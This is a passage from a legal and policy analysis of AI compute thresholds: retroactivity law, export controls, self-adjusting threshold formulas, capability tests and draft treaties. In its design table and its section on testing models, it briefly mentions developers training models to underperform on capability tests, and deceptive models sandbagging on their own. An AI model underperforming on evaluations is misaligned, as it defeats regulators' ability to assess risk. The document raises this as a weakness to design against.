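Justice Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work and defines a rule as having future effect. He observed that retroactive rulemaking was "evidently not a device indispensable to efficient government", according to *Retroactivity and Administrative Rulemaking*. Scalia also recognised what he called secondary retroactivity, where a rule changes the future results of a past transaction. For example, a new tax on an existing trust's future income makes the trust less attractive, but it doesn't tax past income. Most rules that affect existing compute contracts would be secondarily retroactive. In Scalia's view, an agency may make such rules, but a court can strike one down if it is unreasonable.

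### How far back can Congress reach?

When Congress clearly chooses to make a law retroactive, the main limit is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which in economic cases usually requires only a rational reason. In 1980 Congress imposed a charge on employers that left certain shared pension plans, including any that had left in the previous five months. It backdated the charge to stop employers from rushing to leave while it debated the bill, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1984. A law that lowered a compute threshold could be backdated in a similar way to discourage developers from rushing to complete large training runs before it passed.

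A law that reaches back several decades is more likely to be struck down. Eastern Enterprises had left coal mining in the 1960s, but the Coal Act of 1992 made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it. The expected cost was between $50 million and $100 million. O'Connor (1998), writing for four justices in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, found that the Act violated the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. She reasoned that the Act placed a severe burden on a few companies that could not have foreseen it.

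Justice Kennedy supplied the fifth vote against the Act, but on due process grounds. He thought the Takings Clause didn't apply because Congress had demanded money without taking any particular property. The four dissenters also rejected the takings argument and would have upheld the Act. A majority agreed on the result but not the reason, so lower courts have had trouble applying the decision. *Nontraditional Takings and the Coal Act* (1999) notes that the lower courts in the case had relied more heavily on due process.

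Companies have found it hard to use the case to avoid smaller liabilities for harm they helped to cause. The aluminium company Alcan cited it when the government sued to recover the cost of cleaning up a hazardous waste site. The court refused to dismiss the government's claim because Alcan's possible liability of $5 million was much smaller than Eastern's and related to Alcan's own past conduct. A developer whose model causes damage would probably be in a position closer to Alcan's than to Eastern's. A chip seller whose customer trained the model years later would have a better argument because it neither built nor controlled the model.

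### What the Contracts Clause adds

The Constitution also forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The Contracts Clause doesn't bind Congress, so California would have to justify a restriction on existing compute contracts more fully than Congress would.

In practice the extra test is fairly lenient. A 2002 Minnesota law made divorce automatically cancel a person's choice of their spouse as life insurance beneficiary. Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, in 1998. They divorced in 2007, and he died in 2011 without changing the form. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Melin. It first asked whether the law had substantially impaired the contract, considering how far the law undermined the bargain, upset reasonable expectations and prevented people from protecting their rights. The Court found no substantial impairment, because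 most divorced people would want the change and anyone who didn't could send in a new form. If it had found one, it would have asked whether the law was a reasonable way to advance a significant public purpose.

A compute customer can't avoid a training ban by sending in a form, as the policyholder in *Sveen* could, so a ban could be a substantial impairment. The state would then have to defend the ban's purpose, and preventing a biological attack should be easier to defend than protecting a local company from competition. The Court has also given less weight to the parties' expectations in heavily regulated industries. In 1983 it upheld a Kansas limit on prices under existing natural gas contracts, partly because the parties knew that governments regulated gas prices. As more laws regulate AI training, people who sign new compute contracts will find it harder to claim that a new rule surprised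 them. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in *Sveen*, wanted stronger protection for contracts, but no other justice joined him.

The Takings Clause gives contract holders little protection when a rule makes a contract impossible to perform but doesn't take the contract itself. In 1918 the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate for the war, so the company couldn't deliver the cheap steel it had promised to a customer called Omnia. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A chip owner could claim that a new rule had destroyed the chips' value, and a court would weigh the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule. But chips that can't train large models can still run existing ones or train smaller ones, so the loss would rarely be total.

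### Contract sanctity in export law

For about three decades, US export law had a special rule on existing contracts, which its supporters called "contract sanctity". The rule followed two disputes with American exporters and their foreign partners.

In October 1979 the US government allowed the Soviet Union to buy up to 25 million tonnes of American wheat and corn over a year. On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter suspended shipments above the 8 million tonnes a year that an earlier agreement guaranteed. He also stopped shipments of soybeans and some other animal feed. Exporters could no longer deliver about 18 million tonnes of grain and soybean products that they had contracted to sell.

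The government bought 202 of these contracts for about $2.4 billion and resold them, mostly to the same exporters, for about $2.1 billion. GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981) put the provisional loss, including the cost of delaying deliveries, at about $475 million. GAO found little documentation that the purchases had been necessary. Some exporters may have profited, because the suspension lowered the price of grain they still had to buy for other customers. The Soviet Union made up most of the shortfall with its own stocks and imports from elsewhere.

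The second dispute was about a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies under American licences. His stated aim was to "advance our objective of reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library, 1982).

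A European manufacturer could now lose the right to fill an order because it had licensed American technology years earlier. The European Community (1982) protested that the rule covered some technology regardless of when it had left the United States, and that it disrupted contracts already under way. It argued that goods and technology had no nationality that would make them subject to American law abroad. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce also called the measures retroactive. Companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany defied the ban. The United States then cut them off from American oil and gas equipment, according to another brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982). Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

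Congress limited the President's power in 1985. The text appears in the U.S. Code's *Foreign policy controls* (1994). The President could no longer use foreign-policy controls to block exports under a contract signed before he reported the planned controls to Congress, or under an existing licence. A company couldn't gain protection by signing after the report but before the controls began. The exception required the President to certify that:

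- a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests;
- stopping the contracts would help to remedy it; and
- the controls would last only as long as the threat did.

The protection was weaker than it looked. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, was advising on whether Reagan should sign the bill. He pointed out that the clause didn't apply to controls the President imposed under a separate emergency powers law (Roberts (1985), in *Enrolled Bill S. 883*). In the same file, the White House budget office described the exception as "sufficiently broad" to let the President break contracts when strategic interests were at risk. The clause also didn't cover national-security controls, which were in a separate section of the Act. The government has defended its AI chip controls mainly on national-security grounds, so the clause might not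 have protected chip contracts even if Congress had kept it.

Congress did not keep the earlier contract-sanctity clause in the 2018 export control statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2018). The statute requires the President to apply controls whether or not an export takes place under "a purchase order or other contract requirement". The Commerce Department may also suspend or revoke licences, though it can still create exceptions, such as savings clauses for goods already on their way.

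Some of the old protection may survive in the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy* mentions contract-sanctity provisions for particular controls, and the 2018 statute left existing rules in force until someone changed them. But Commerce can end an exporter's exemption by changing the regulation.

The 2018 statute also exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its definition of a rule and its provisions on public comment and judicial review. Scalia's argument against retroactive rules therefore has little force here. Kennedy's still applies, because it rests on what Congress authorised, and the 2018 statute gives Commerce no express power to make retroactive rules. An exporter whose contract becomes useless would generally have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, rather than just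 that the rule was unreasonable.

The clause would have been a poor fit for compute in any case. It had no time limit, so it protected a contract until the parties finished performing it. Unlike a tonne of corn, reserved computing power becomes more useful to its buyer while the contract runs, because AI training becomes more efficient.

### Legitimate expectations in Europe

EU law has no direct counterpart to the Contracts Clause. The EU's Court of Justice relies on two general principles, legal certainty and the protection of legitimate expectations. A measure normally can't take effect before its publication. The Court allows exceptions if the measure's purpose requires an earlier date and lawmakers properly respect the legitimate expectations of the people affected.

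A new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of a situation that began under the old law and is still continuing, unless lawmakers provide otherwise. A five-year compute contract would usually count as a continuing situation, so a training run under it in 2028 would be subject to the rules in force that year.

Sometimes the authorities still have to ease the transition to a new rule. In 1972 the European Commission abruptly ended payments that protected exporters of certain oilseeds from currency movements. A French company, CNTA, had already committed itself to export contracts under the old system. The Court held in 1975 that the Commission should have provided transitional measures, since no overriding public interest prevented it. CNTA received no damages, however, because it had suffered no exchange loss. In 1990 the Court gave stronger protection to an importer whose Chilean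 apples were already at sea when the Commission suspended import licences. In that case, EU rules already required the Commission to consider goods in transit.

A company's case is strongest when an authority has encouraged its expectations. Mulder, a Dutch farmer, had accepted an EU payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new quotas depended on how much milk farmers had sold in a year when he had sold none. The Court ruled in his favour in 1988. A developer would have a similar argument if the Commission had promised to keep the 10^25 threshold until 2030. Without such a promise its case is weak, because the Court expects a careful business to plan for changes it can foresee, and under the AI Act the Commission must amend the threshold as technology changes.

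### Who may move the number?

Congress can let an agency set a threshold if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs, based on his findings about costs, to equalise production costs at home and abroad. A law that required an agency to keep a compute threshold at the level needed for a stated capability would have a similar structure.

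People can go to prison for violating a rule that an official made under a power granted by Congress. Congress let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who were convicted of making a newly listed drug called Euphoria, argued that only Congress could create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power in 1991. The case is a close precedent for reclassifying AI systems because an official's decision made an activity a crime from then on.

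Outside bodies can supply the figures if the agency keeps the final decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company helps calculate what telecoms firms owe to a fund for affordable service, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) remained in charge. A regulator could probably use an efficiency estimate from Epoch AI if it also kept the final decision. The three dissenting justices wanted a stricter limit on what Congress can delegate, so an ambitious compute law would be open to challenge.

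State courts apply their own constitutions, and they disagree about laws that automatically adopt whatever an outside body publishes next. Pennsylvania once required doctors to assess injured workers under "the most recent edition" of a medical association's guide. The state's Supreme Court struck this down in 2017 because it let the association change workers' rights without direction from the legislature. In 1968, however, California's Supreme Court approved a proposed formula under which the city of Alhambra would pay its firefighters at least the average of what Los Angeles city and county paid theirs, partly because the Los Angeles authorities had their own reasons not to pay too much. An index of AI efficiency would need a comparable safeguard, since a company that helped to produce it might profit from moving the threshold.

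In the EU, the legislature can let the Commission amend only "non-essential" parts of a law, and must define the scope of that power. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the compute threshold. It is unsettled whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula that updates the threshold automatically. The European Parliament and the Council can object each time the Commission adopts a new figure, but they might get only one chance to object to a formula, when the Commission adopts it.

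### Triggers that nobody can calculate

Due process also requires fair notice of what the law forbids. A Kentucky law banned business agreements that raised a product's price above its "real value", which the state's courts defined as the price it would have sold for under normal market conditions without the agreement. In 1914 the Supreme Court threw out a harvester company's convictions under this law because the company could only guess what that price would have been.

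Effective compute has a similar weakness. It depends on how much compute a developer would have needed with an earlier year's methods, and the model needed to find out may never have been trained. A physical count is easier to defend, even with the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts. The Supreme Court explained in 2008 that a law is vague if people can't tell which fact matters, but not just because that fact is hard to prove. Unlike a physical threshold, an undefined "capability-adjusted" threshold may leave developers unsure what to count.

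Courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can study the rules and ask the regulator for advice. They also tolerate more if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. A compute law would benefit from this tolerance if it imposed modest civil penalties and let developers ask for a ruling before a training run.

They would help less if a regulator changed its position afterwards. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. Similarly, a regulator that revised its efficiency estimate in June couldn't fairly penalise a developer for relying on the old one in March.

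### A fine for a run that was lawful

If the 2027 law made the customer's 2026 run a crime, American courts would strike that part down. The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were lawful when people committed them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar ban.

The ex post facto ban applies less clearly to civil fines. Since 1798, American courts have applied the ban only to punishment, although a civil penalty can count as punishment if it is severe enough. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, Justice Thomas (1998) said the ban reflected the objection to retroactive laws even more clearly than the Takings Clause did, but no other justice joined his opinion.

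An agency couldn't impose the fine without express authority from Congress, and courts would read an unclear statute as applying only to later runs. They might strike down even a clear one. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate former miners for lung disease. It accepted the law as a way to spread the costs of mining, but said it would hesitate to approve the same liability as deterrence or punishment. A charge on past large runs to pay for safety research would therefore be more likely to survive than a fine, particularly if it were modest and covered only recent runs.

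### A ban on further runs

A ban on new training runs above 10^25 FLOP is prospective even if the customer signed its contract before the ban. Congress could impose the ban if it had a rational reason, and Commerce could impose export restrictions within the powers Congress gave it in 2018. A state would also have to satisfy the Contracts Clause. The customer may still owe its supplier for capacity it can't use as planned, but under the Omnia decision the government probably wouldn't have to compensate the customer.

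A training run that is already under way is a harder case. Suppose the ban takes effect when the customer has completed 2.4 × 10^25 of its planned 3 × 10^25 operations. The government couldn't punish the customer for operations completed before that date, but it could order the customer to stop. The customer would then lose most of the value of the work unless the partly trained model was already useful. American law gives the customer no clear right to finish. In the EU, the customer could compare itself to the importer with apples at sea, but a specific rule protected that importer. The Commission could also argue that the danger was an overriding reason to act at once.

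### A report on an older model

A duty to report a model trained in 2026 could be retroactive or prospective, depending on what triggers it. If the training triggers it, the law seems to add a duty to a completed transaction, but if the duty applies because the company still runs the model in 2027, the law regulates present conduct.

The US Supreme Court divided over a similar question in *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012). Vartelas, a permanent resident, had pleaded guilty to a crime in 1994. Under a 1996 law, he could lose his right to return to the country if he took a short trip abroad. The majority considered this a new penalty for the old crime, while three dissenters thought the law regulated his later trip. The majority distinguished laws that stop people with criminal records from owning guns, because those laws address a present danger. A reporting duty for models still in use fits that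 reasoning well, since other people can misuse a model today no matter how long ago the developer trained it.

Export law already imposes a continuing duty of this kind. Under the 2018 statute, a company that has made a statement to Commerce in connection with a licence must report any material change in the facts or in its intentions. If an operator told Commerce in 2025 that its chips would run a bank's software, it would have to report a later plan to train large models with them, even if the hosting contract stayed the same.

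Requiring a report on a model that the developer has deleted would be harder to justify as a response to present danger, though a regulator might still want the information for research. The developer may have kept no record of the compute it used, because no law required one at the time. A government could ask for any surviving records, but fining the developer for not keeping records in 2026 would punish conduct that was lawful then.

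## What would a threshold that adjusts itself require?

Governments can usually apply a lower threshold to future training runs, but they still need a way to choose the number. A law can let officials set it, set it by formula, or tie it to an event such as the training of a bigger model. The designs that track danger most closely depend on data that only developers have, while those that outsiders can easily check may become poor measures of danger within a few years.

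### Six designs

| Design | How it works | Data it needs | Who supplies the data | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Officials reconsider the number on a fixed date and may leave it alone | Whatever evidence they ask for | Developers, researchers, the public | Lobby for delay, since the old number stays until someone acts |
| Agency rulemaking | An agency adopts a new number when it sees a need | A reasoned case for the change | Agency staff, who may rely on the industry | Give the agency one-sided forecasts, or challenge every change in court |
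| Formula, T(t) = T0 / g^t | The number falls each year by the rate at which training efficiency grows | An estimate of g | Independent researchers, ideally with developers' private results | Keep the best methods secret, so that progress looks slow |
| Line tied to the largest model so far | The number stays at, say, a tenth of the largest training run | The compute used for that run | The leading developer | Train one huge model, which lifts the line above the others |
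| Capability test or index | The law covers any model that scores above a set level | Test results for each model | The developer or government testers | Choose easy tests, or train the model to underperform |
| Developer's size or spending | The law covers a developer once its revenue, staff or spending passes a set figure | Accounts and invoices | The developer, its auditors and its compute suppliers | Split the business, or train through a smaller company |

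Under a review like California's, or under ordinary rulemaking, the old number stays in force if nobody acts. Lawmakers could reverse this by writing a formula into the law and letting officials override it. Delay would then no longer help people who prefer the old number. Heim and Koessler think that even an automatic threshold should let regulators correct it as they learn which models are risky. They also want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a change is due.

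*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, compares possible thresholds by when a developer can first know the figure, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does fairly well on these criteria, as it does under California's review criteria. A count of a model's commercial users exists only after release, which is too late for a rule about how the developer handles its training data. Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may decide that it doesn't, a problem the report says arose with an earlier AI policy in New York.

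### Three years of a formula

A formula's results depend almost entirely on the rate g, so it is less objective than it looks. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and applies three values of g from the range of published estimates.

| g per year | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Time for 3,000 A100s to perform that many operations at their rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 × 10^25 | about a year |
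| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 46 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 8 minutes |

At the highest rate, a graduate student with one A100 could reach the threshold in 17 days, and the law would then cover them. The highest threshold in the table is 64,000 times the lowest. Errors in the rate also compound: a regulator that uses a rate of 3 when the true rate is 1.5 sets the threshold at half the right level after one year, an eighth after three and a thirty-second after five.

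The right rate depends on whom the law is meant to cover, so the regulator can't choose it just by picking the most careful study. A rate that suits the field as a whole would miss the most efficient followers. The followers' own rate, the source of the figure of 60, can't last for years.

The formula has a big advantage over a threshold in effective compute. The regulator estimates g once, for everybody, and each developer continues to count physical operations. A developer can therefore tell before a run whether the law will apply, and a supplier can still check the count. But the law treats all developers as equally efficient, so one with unusually good private methods could train a much more capable model than others could below the threshold.

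Lawmakers can limit the damage from a bad estimate by capping each yearly update, for example by never dividing the threshold by more than 3. After three years, an estimate of 1.5 still gives 3 × 10^25, while estimates of 3 and 60 both give 3.7 × 10^24. The gap between the highest and lowest results shrinks from 64,000-fold to eightfold. The cap protects developers from an exaggerated estimate, but if the true rate was 60, the threshold would be 8,000 times too high, and the public would bear the risk.

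A floor stops the threshold from falling to a level that nobody can enforce. If the threshold were cut by a factor of 3 each year, it would reach a floor of 10^24 FLOP at the fifth update. Some other trigger, such as a capability test, would have to cover dangerous models trained with less compute than that.

The size of each cut matters too. At a g of 3, monthly cuts would be about 9 per cent each, well within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's own count. Yearly cuts are easier to follow, but they leave the threshold out of date for longer, especially if developers also get notice. With six months' notice and a g of 3, a threshold that was right when announced is 1.7 times too high when it takes effect and 5.2 times too high just before the next one replaces it. The regulator can offset most of this by setting the threshold at the level it expects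 to be right halfway through the year in which it will apply. The threshold then starts 1.7 times too low and ends 1.7 times too high.

It also helps to re-estimate the total gain since the base date at every update, instead of multiplying yearly estimates together. The formula becomes T(t) = T0 / G(t), where G(t) is the latest estimate of the total gain. If researchers find that they overestimated progress in 2027, the 2029 update corrects the mistake, and the threshold may go up. With a chain of yearly estimates, the 2027 error would stay in the threshold until someone corrected it.

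Another option is to set the initial threshold lower. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise regulators and companies to leave margins of safety where risk estimates are uncertain. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten for post-training methods that nobody has invented yet. If those methods didn't use up the buffer, it would absorb almost six years of efficiency gains at a g of 1.5, two years at 3 and seven months at 60.

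### A line that follows the largest model

A threshold tied to the largest training run does not depend on g. Its main advantage is that the number of regulated models may stay manageable. The best evidence for this is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many released models will pass various thresholds by the end of 2028. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

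| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Above 10^27, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

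The first three columns are running totals, but the last counts only each year's new models, so they can't be compared directly. The medians for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply about 48 new models in 2028, compared with 15 for the threshold tied to the largest model. Setting the latter at about a third of the largest run's compute would cover six to eight new models a year, and setting it at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

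To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023. In that period, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for about 90 per cent of the training compute.

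The last column stays steady largely because of this method. If the biggest models always take the same share of the total, and the largest run is always a similar fraction of it, the number of models near the top can't change much, however fast the total grows. The forecast would be wrong if compute became concentrated in two or three companies, or if many more companies began training at the largest scale.

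The forecasts did well against the first counts. They predicted 23 AI models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's database had 24. By mid-April 2025 there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. If both counts had kept growing at that pace, they would have reached about 45 and 7 by December, which are the medians in the table, but three and a half months is a short test. The intervals also contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning had fitted their forecasting model to data that included those years.

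Statements from late 2026 are harder to compare because they aren't counts. Leading models reportedly use about 10^27 FLOP, which is consistent with a forecast of two such models by the end of the year. An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that training compute hasn't risen for every capable model as it has for the largest ones. The true totals may also be higher than any published count, since the database lists only models notable for their cost, use, performance or influence.

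A steady 15 models a year might suit a regulator with a small staff, but a threshold of this kind can stop covering a model that is no safer than before. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^27 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that. The law then covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A year later, another company trains a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, and the older model is no longer covered. Its weights are the same, and new tools may have made it more capable. The AI Diffusion Rule, which tied its threshold to the leading open-weight model, could have stopped covering closed models in the same way.

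A company with several models just below its largest could move all of them below the threshold by training one bigger model. At DeepSeek V3's prices, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $6.4 billion, so nobody would do this just to avoid paperwork. But a company that wants the bigger model anyway would still raise the threshold, exempting its own smaller models and those of its competitors. The threshold also can't fall, because it is tied to the largest run so far. If developers turn to smaller, better-trained models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, a threshold set close to that record may miss the most capable model on the market.

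Releasing older models from oversight makes more sense if the threshold is meant to catch abilities that nobody has seen before. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include because their abilities are the hardest to predict. By the time a model is two generations old, a regulator may know enough about it to stop overseeing it. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes testing each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold only if the tests find none. A model would then leave oversight because of test results, and a competitor's larger training run would not affect its status.

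### Testing every model

A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. It would need no estimate of g, because a model trained with better methods scores higher. But nobody can test a model before training begins, so the developer would find out only during or after training whether the law covers it.

The tests are also weak. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result a lot, and that it is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability. A developer can pick tests on which its model does badly, or train it to do badly. A deceptive model might underperform without its developer's help. An index that combines many tests is harder to manipulate than a single test, but someone has to decide how much each test counts.

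An early draft of California's SB 1047 combined a capability test with a compute count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the draft covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the comparison year was fixed, the rule would have tightened as methods improved without any official having to act. But no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one. Legislators replaced the clause before passing the bill. *Transformer* calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge" but says that fast-moving industries sometimes need one.

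Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the compute count and correct it for known shortcuts:

- Fine-tuning would count once it took more than 15 per cent of the original training compute.
- For a model that learned from another model, regulators would allow for a saving of up to a factor of ten. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and pass the EU's threshold.
- For a model that a developer made by enlarging an existing one, regulators would assume a saving of 20 to 76 per cent. At the top of that range, they would multiply the count by about 4.2.
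- Heavy use of compute per answer would count too. Increasing it by a factor of 100 to 1,000 above the most economical level usually saves about a factor of 100 in training.

Corrections like these would reduce the incentive to distil a model just to stay below the threshold. But they would need updating as methods change, which brings back the original problem with more numbers to maintain. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed for this purpose. The 15 per cent rule, like the EU's one-third rule, would also have missed work on the scale of DeepSeek's R1.

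### Compute first, tests second

Heim and Koessler would apply a compute threshold first and capability tests second. A developer whose planned run exceeds the threshold notifies the regulator, tests the model and assesses its risks. It may also have to take precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft. The results determine which safeguards the developer has to keep, and it can drop the precautions if the model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency already assesses ecological risks this way, first checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and studying the site more thoroughly only if it does.

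The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that many techniques make a model much better without using more training compute.

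Heim and Koessler accept some of these points but think Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. If regulators use a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, a rough link between compute and risk may be enough. A threshold that adjusts itself would address the complaint about hard-coding but not the one about uncertainty, since a regulator that doesn't know how compute relates to risk also doesn't know how far to move the threshold.

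Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because it costs money. By contrast, companies generally want to grow, so few will stay small to avoid laws that regulate by size, such as the Dodd-Frank Act, which treats large banks differently from small ones. Ball cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

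Ball then argues that the threshold fails whether lawmakers raise it or leave it alone. If they raise it to keep up with the largest models, it covers only a few big companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities below the threshold. If they leave it at 10^26, it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball wrote this in 2024, and the first argument has held up less well than the second, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, which tests heavily.

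Company size also has problems as a trigger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on general company features, such as number of employees. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by the usual measures when their report came out. A size threshold could also cover a huge retailer or bank that was only trying out AI. A threshold based on a company's yearly spending on compute would be better targeted, and it would catch a developer that ran thousands of small experiments without one large training run. Compute suppliers could confirm the figure from their invoices. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed sum buys more compute every year, so this threshold would also need adjusting.

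Defenders of compute thresholds reply to both critics that a regulator has to choose somehow which models to test. Transformer argues that without a cheap first filter, every start-up would have to run expensive tests on every new model, and only the largest companies could afford them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the harm from a mistake depends on what the rule requires. If a threshold only makes developers register their models, setting it too low causes some unnecessary paperwork at worst. A rule that bans certain models or uses needs a much more careful comparison of costs and benefits.

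The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball would still let governments require reports from developers that use the most compute. Bommasani and colleagues say that compute shouldn't be used alone and may work best as an initial filter. They mainly disagree about whether the filter catches enough to be worth having.

What a self-adjusting threshold requires depends on the models it misses. Capability tests can clear a harmless model that the compute threshold caught by mistake, but they can't find a dangerous one below the threshold, because nobody tests that model. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more tests. At some point, it takes less work to look for small dangerous models directly. Regulators could test the most widely downloaded ones, for example, or follow up tips from researchers. The European Commission's power to designate individual models below 10^25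 FLOP allows for this.

### Treaties with limits that fall

An outdated threshold matters more if it decides which training runs are illegal. Several draft treaties would use compute thresholds this way. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. Miotti recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time and, in the draft's summary, expects countries to lower both limits. Member states would review the ban's limit at least once a year, and a future international agency would adjust both limits. The draft contains no formula for setting new limits and no explanation of how countries that disagree would settle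 on one. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, also starts at 10^24 FLOP and would have an international body called MAGIC update the number.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. To stop developers from lowering their count by using less precise arithmetic, the draft would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

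A technical body would propose changes to the limits. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could refuse. With a g of 3, the right threshold changes by less than 10 per cent in 30 days, so ordinary progress would hardly ever justify using this power. It is better suited to a sudden discovery like the Transformer, which alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

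The technical body would also learn from the approval process how fast methods were improving. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during training. This is far more access than any regulator gets under the EU's or California's law. With it, the body could measure the efficiency of current methods instead of waiting for companies to publish.

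If the coalition lowered the limit on training runs, it would also have to lower the number of chips it permits outside monitored data centres. The draft allows up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes cheating slow. With a limit of 10^23, the same chips could pass it in 73 days. At a g of 3, the permitted number would have to drop from 16 to less than one within three years, and the coalition would have to start monitoring single chips.

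For this reason, MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If the restrictions worked, g would stay close to 1 and the limits would rarely need to change. Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea. They also expect some progress to continue despite the restrictions.

*The Closing Window*, by their MIRI colleague Peter Barnett, describes when limits on compute stop working. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, no realistic threshold would help. Governments could run into trouble well before then, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch much smaller groups of chips. Barnett also thinks it would be very hard to verify that a developer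 had deleted every copy. Lowering a limit a year late can therefore do lasting damage, which is the main reason these drafts start with limits below the largest models of their time.

Domestic laws can include the emergency change and regular data collection without the ban. But a country that acted alone would have little control over g, because its developers could use methods published anywhere.

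### The minimum machinery

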